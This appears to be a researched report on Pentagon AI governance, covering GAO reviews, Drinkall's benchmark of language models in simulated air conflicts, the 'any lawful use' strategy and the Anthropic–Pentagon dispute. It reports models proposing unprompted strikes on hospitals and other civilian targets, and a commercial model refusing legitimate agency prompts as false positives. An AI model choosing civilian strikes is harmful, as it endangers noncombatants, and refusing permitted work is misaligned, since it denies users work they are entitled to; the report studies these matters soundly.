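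The Toolkit is meant to identify risks, so the six that had identified some are not worrying for that reason. The four that had found none may not have looked hard enough, or may have been at too early a stage.

These counts are limited evidence. GAO cautioned that they cannot show how common the problems are across the department, which had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026 and probably had more. The components supplied the answers themselves. In NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that some projects were at an early stage. A project's requirements can also match the tenets without including any error rates, so the other six may not have been much further along.

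Components could fall short of the tenets without breaking a rule. Czyz told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, "so it's not a department instruction", although the Pentagon had signaled that it wanted components to carry them out.

Some components had practical difficulties. Bot Mutiny notes that the Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. This fits CDAO's description of the Toolkit, which it offers on IL2 and IL5 networks, neither of them for secret data. The Air Force complained that it could learn too little about the data and algorithms behind contractors' proprietary models. Testers can still count such a model's mistakes, but they cannot check whether its training data contained enough examples of water tankers.

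Better contracts could help with that, and the Commission had advised agencies in 2020 to set requirements for bidders. In another GAO review, from 2026, Pentagon officials said department policy did not require them to collect lessons from buying AI. GAO concluded that agencies were missing chances to learn which contract terms work, including those on data rights and testing.

### The council, the staff and the unfinished work

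The Working Council was supposed to help components with problems like these, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four components told GAO they had difficulties during the gap that "would have benefited from collaboration", according to Bot Mutiny. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its share of the Pathway, and the Air Force struggled to find out how other components did things while it built its own governance structure. The council resumed meeting but still had no charter, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

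In the same month, the Pentagon moved CDAO down a level, placing it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The office had reported directly to the Deputy Secretary, who had launched the program. As of February 2026, CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of the ten positions the Pentagon authorized in 2023, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during the restructuring. Survey respondents had said that better access to expertise would help them, NPR reported.

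CDAO's records showed 29 of the 64 lines of effort unfinished in April 2026, according to EconoTimes. The Pentagon had therefore completed 35, or 55 percent, about four years after it published the Pathway. The percentage is a rough guide at best, because the lines vary so much in difficulty. One of the first that components completed was to designate or hire their Responsible AI leads, which is much easier than agreeing on an error rate for a target recognizer.

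GAO recommended that CDAO define the council's roles, responsibilities and meeting schedule, and deal with the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations by email. A GAO representative confirmed to NPR that the Pentagon had carried out neither by October 22, only eight days after publication.

An older recommendation gives more reason for doubt. GAO had asked the Pentagon for a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce, and the Pentagon had partially agreed. In September 2025 GAO still listed that recommendation as open and had received no further information. GAO has now suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI. The two new recommendations would give components a regular place to take their questions and more people to answer them, but neither would require a project to write down how many civilian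 trucks its software is allowed to misidentify.

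## Language models and the "any lawful use" rule, 2025 and 2026

The vehicle recognizer in the Toolkit example does one job, and the team that runs it can raise or lower its operating threshold. A large language model handles many tasks, from summarizing intelligence to drafting plans, and its developer has already trained it to favor some answers and refuse some requests. An agency that buys one has no comparable setting for changing those preferences. It can write instructions for the model and restrict what the model connects to, but otherwise it has to ask the developer for another version or choose another developer.

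Anthropic, for example, trains its model Claude to follow a written "constitution" of principles, which include respect for privacy and political freedom, according to the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Privacy is also on the NSCAI's list of values, but in this case Anthropic decided how to weigh it against being helpful.

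The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes two further layers in the commercial version of Claude: software that monitors for harmful activity and sometimes intervenes, and a usage policy that sets the developer's rules for customers. Claude Gov, the version the Pentagon began using in March 2025, has a weaker monitor. It records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see, and it cannot change what the model does.

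A developer's settings may suit the public but not an agency. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners worked out a fix. These refusals were false positives, and the agency could not correct them by adjusting a threshold itself.

### Drinkall's benchmark

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, measured how much models differ in the targets they select. The study tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1, all from companies with Pentagon contracts. It ran 90 simulated crises, 30 per model, with ten of each model's crises set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East. In each crisis, one model played six fictional countries in a 14-turn air conflict. Every turn, each country could take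 three actions from a list of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes.

Half of the actions were strikes. Five were on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals, and five on what Drinkall calls dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations. The law has no dual-use category, since a bridge is either a military objective or not, but strikes on these targets call for particular care over proportionality and precautions.

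Drinkall gave each civilian and dual-use target a simulated noncombatant casualty value (SNCV), modeled on the Pentagon's old NCV, by averaging the civilian casualties in three real attacks. A bridge has a value of 5, a railway station 30, a refugee camp 86 and a hospital 210. Four metrics follow:

- **Civilian target rate:** the number of strikes on civilian targets, divided by the number of crises.
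- **Dual-use target rate:** the same calculation for dual-use targets.
- **Mean SNCV:** the average value of all the civilian and dual-use strikes a model selected.
- **Max SNCV:** the highest value in each crisis, averaged over all the crises.

The civilian target rate measures distinction, and the two SNCV figures measure tolerance for civilian harm. Drinkall also reported a breach rate, the share of crises with at least one strike on a civilian target.

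| Result | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach rate | 66.7% | about 33% | 16.7% |
| Civilian strikes per crisis | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per crisis | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Mean SNCV, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Mean SNCV, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

The list of actions named the targets, so a strike on a hospital was not a case of mistaken identity. Such strikes were a small share of the models' actions. Six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns make 252 actions, and LLaMA-3.1's 3.47 civilian strikes are about 1.4 percent of that total. But if an agency treats a deliberate strike on civilians as a disallowed outcome, even one is a failure, so the breach rate is the relevant measure.

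Across the three models, the mean SNCV rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test with one question per model would have missed this increase. Drinkall contrasts the benchmark with a 2025 study in which Mavi and colleagues gave models unlawful targeting orders and counted refusals. That method cannot detect when a model proposes an unlawful strike that nobody ordered.

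The choice of model affected the results more than the setting did, with some exceptions. Gemini-2.5 selected 82 percent more strikes on dual-use targets when Drinkall placed the same crisis in the Middle East instead of the South China Sea.

The metrics have weaknesses as requirements. Suppose a model bombs one hospital and nothing else, for a mean SNCV of 210. If it also bombs 20 bridges, the expected casualties rise to 310, but the mean falls to about 15 across the 21 targets. The Max SNCV is 210 in both cases, so an agency would need at least both figures, and preferably the total. The benchmark also doesn't measure precautions, because each target's value is fixed and a smaller bomb or a strike at a quieter hour would not lower it. Like the NCV, it has no term for military advantage, so it doesn't measure proportionality either.

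Drinkall acknowledged that filling half the list with strikes may have encouraged aggression, and that the casualty values are rough approximations meant only for comparing models. LLaMA-3.1's late figure of 37.4 is therefore not comparable with the NCV of 30 for the invasion of Iraq. The study also had no human baseline, so nobody knows how often officers playing the same game would have bombed a hospital.

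The sample is also small. The data do not clearly separate GPT-4o from Gemini-2.5 on breach rates, and even a model with no civilian strikes in 30 crises could have a true breach rate of 10 percent (the chance of seeing none would be 0.9^30 ≈ 0.04). All three models are now out of date, and Drinkall tested the public versions, not ones adapted for military use. The results are therefore weak evidence about the models the Pentagon uses in late 2026. They better support Drinkall's main conclusion, that an agency choosing a model is also choosing a level of legal and moral risk, since the three models behaved differently in identical crises.

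### The January 2026 strategy

On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth sent a six-page AI strategy to the leaders of the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. The strategy set a different test for choosing models (Department of War, 2026). Under the heading "Responsible AI", Hegseth barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses". He also required models to be free of usage policies that may limit lawful military applications.

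Two orders put this into practice. The CDAO had 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity as a primary criterion for buying models. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment had 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

In a speech quoted in Tech Policy Press' *How to Think About the Anthropic Pentagon Dispute*, Hegseth said that the days of "equitable AI" were gone. "Equitable" was one of the Pentagon's five AI principles of 2020, but the bias it was aimed at need not be ideological. One example is the recognizer's high error rate for water tankers, which commanders would want to know about whatever their politics. The strategy does not mention the five principles, but it orders CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy.

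An objectivity benchmark could become a testable requirement, because a tester can ask a model for a missile's range and check the answer. It would not cover the behavior that Drinkall measured, because a model can give the correct number of patients in a hospital and still propose bombing it. A tester also could not look up whether a strike is proportionate, because that question has no agreed answer.

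Hegseth's strategy also made existing requirements easier to set aside. He created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements, and he listed testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". Read literally, this allows the board to waive Directive 3000.09, the Responsible AI tenets and any error limit set by a project's own team. The board cannot waive statutes, the Constitution or the country's treaty obligations in war.

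Hegseth justified the hurry by writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well a system's behavior matches what people intend. Delay does carry risks, because if a new model would mistake half as many trucks for missile carriers as the current one, every month spent on paperwork leaves soldiers with the worse model. But the right balance depends on the use, since a mistake in a target list is far more serious than one in a travel form. Hegseth applied the same judgment to the whole department and gave no figures for either risk.

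He also wanted vendors' latest models in use within 30 days of public release. Because models differ, a tester would have to repeat something like Drinkall's 30 crises for each new one. A strict limit would require thousands more. That may be feasible for a simulation that runs automatically, but it is harder for tests with human operators, which the NSCAI's approach to distinction depends on.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

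The Pentagon had begun pressing for the new contract language before Hegseth's memo. It had awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and that fall the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform for the department's staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These bans matched what the NSCAI called disallowed outcomes, though here the vendor had set them.

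Anthropic did not object to military work as such. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote that Claude was already used extensively for intelligence analysis and simulation. His reasons for the two bans differed. He considered Claude not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, a claim that testers could check and that might not hold for a better model. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. Greater accuracy would not resolve that objection, because accurate surveillance of everyone is still mass surveillance. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology supported Anthropic on this point in a court filing that stressed how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect (ACLU and CDT, 2026).

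The Pentagon's case was mainly about control. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a ban, which a commander under attack might not have time to do. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

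Anthropic had less practical power than the word "veto" suggests. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the bans on military use existed only in the contract. The company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. But refusals that Anthropic had trained into Claude would operate without any action by the company.

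Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. That afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, though some had six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems. He also said that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes.

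In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it a fair hearing beforehand and had misused the first statute, which concerns sabotage by "an adversary". She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on March 4, after the designation, to say that they were "very close" to a deal. But she wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor, so her ruling gave Anthropic no right to sell Claude with its restrictions attached.

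The two sides also disagreed about what testing can reveal. Government lawyers argued at a hearing that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Lin noted that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before use, and that the government conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If the lawyers were right about opacity, the same problem applies to models from the vendors that accepted the clause. Their argument also fits poorly with the department's goal of having new models in use within 30 days.

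The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way, two to one, on September 25. The second statute covers manipulation by "any person", not only an adversary. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found ample support for the Pentagon's decision. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users more than once. The dispute over the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

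On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

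### Lawfulness as the only limit

Neither court had to decide whether "any lawful use" is a sufficient limit on a military AI system. The clause falls short of a testable requirement because it prevents vendors from prohibiting lawful uses but does not specify how well the system must work.

Suppose software marks trucks as possible rocket launchers, and an officer reviews each mark before anyone fires. In a month, the software scans 100 launchers and 20,000 civilian trucks, and the officers catch nine of every ten mistakes. These figures are invented.

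| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers found | 95 | 80 |
| Launchers missed | 5 | 20 |
| Civilian trucks marked | 50 | 10 |
| Civilian trucks struck | 5 | 1 |

More truck drivers die at the low threshold, but the high one leaves 15 more launchers able to fire on soldiers or a town. A military lawyer could defend either, since IHL sets no maximum error rate. The law would still rule out some settings, such as one at which most marks were wrong and officers approved them without looking. That leaves the Pentagon a wide range of lawful thresholds, and its choice among them affects who is killed.

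Supporters of the clause can accept all this and still argue that elected government should make the choice. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the Pentagon in court, said in an institute statement that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but should not become embedded in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Vendors' limits may also conflict, and a company can change its own for commercial reasons. If surveillance law is out of date, Congress can amend it for every vendor at once, whereas a usage policy covers only one vendor.

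This is a strong argument about who should decide, and Anthropic itself accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. It is less helpful for establishing whether anyone has decided. Some of the components GAO surveyed reported having no requirements that matched the Responsible AI tenets, and removing a vendor's limits does not create them.

Officials also need information that vendors hold. In a January 15 email, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposed limits came from knowing its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A contract could require a vendor to disclose its test results and the kinds of requests its model refuses, and let officials set acceptable error rates and forbid particular uses.
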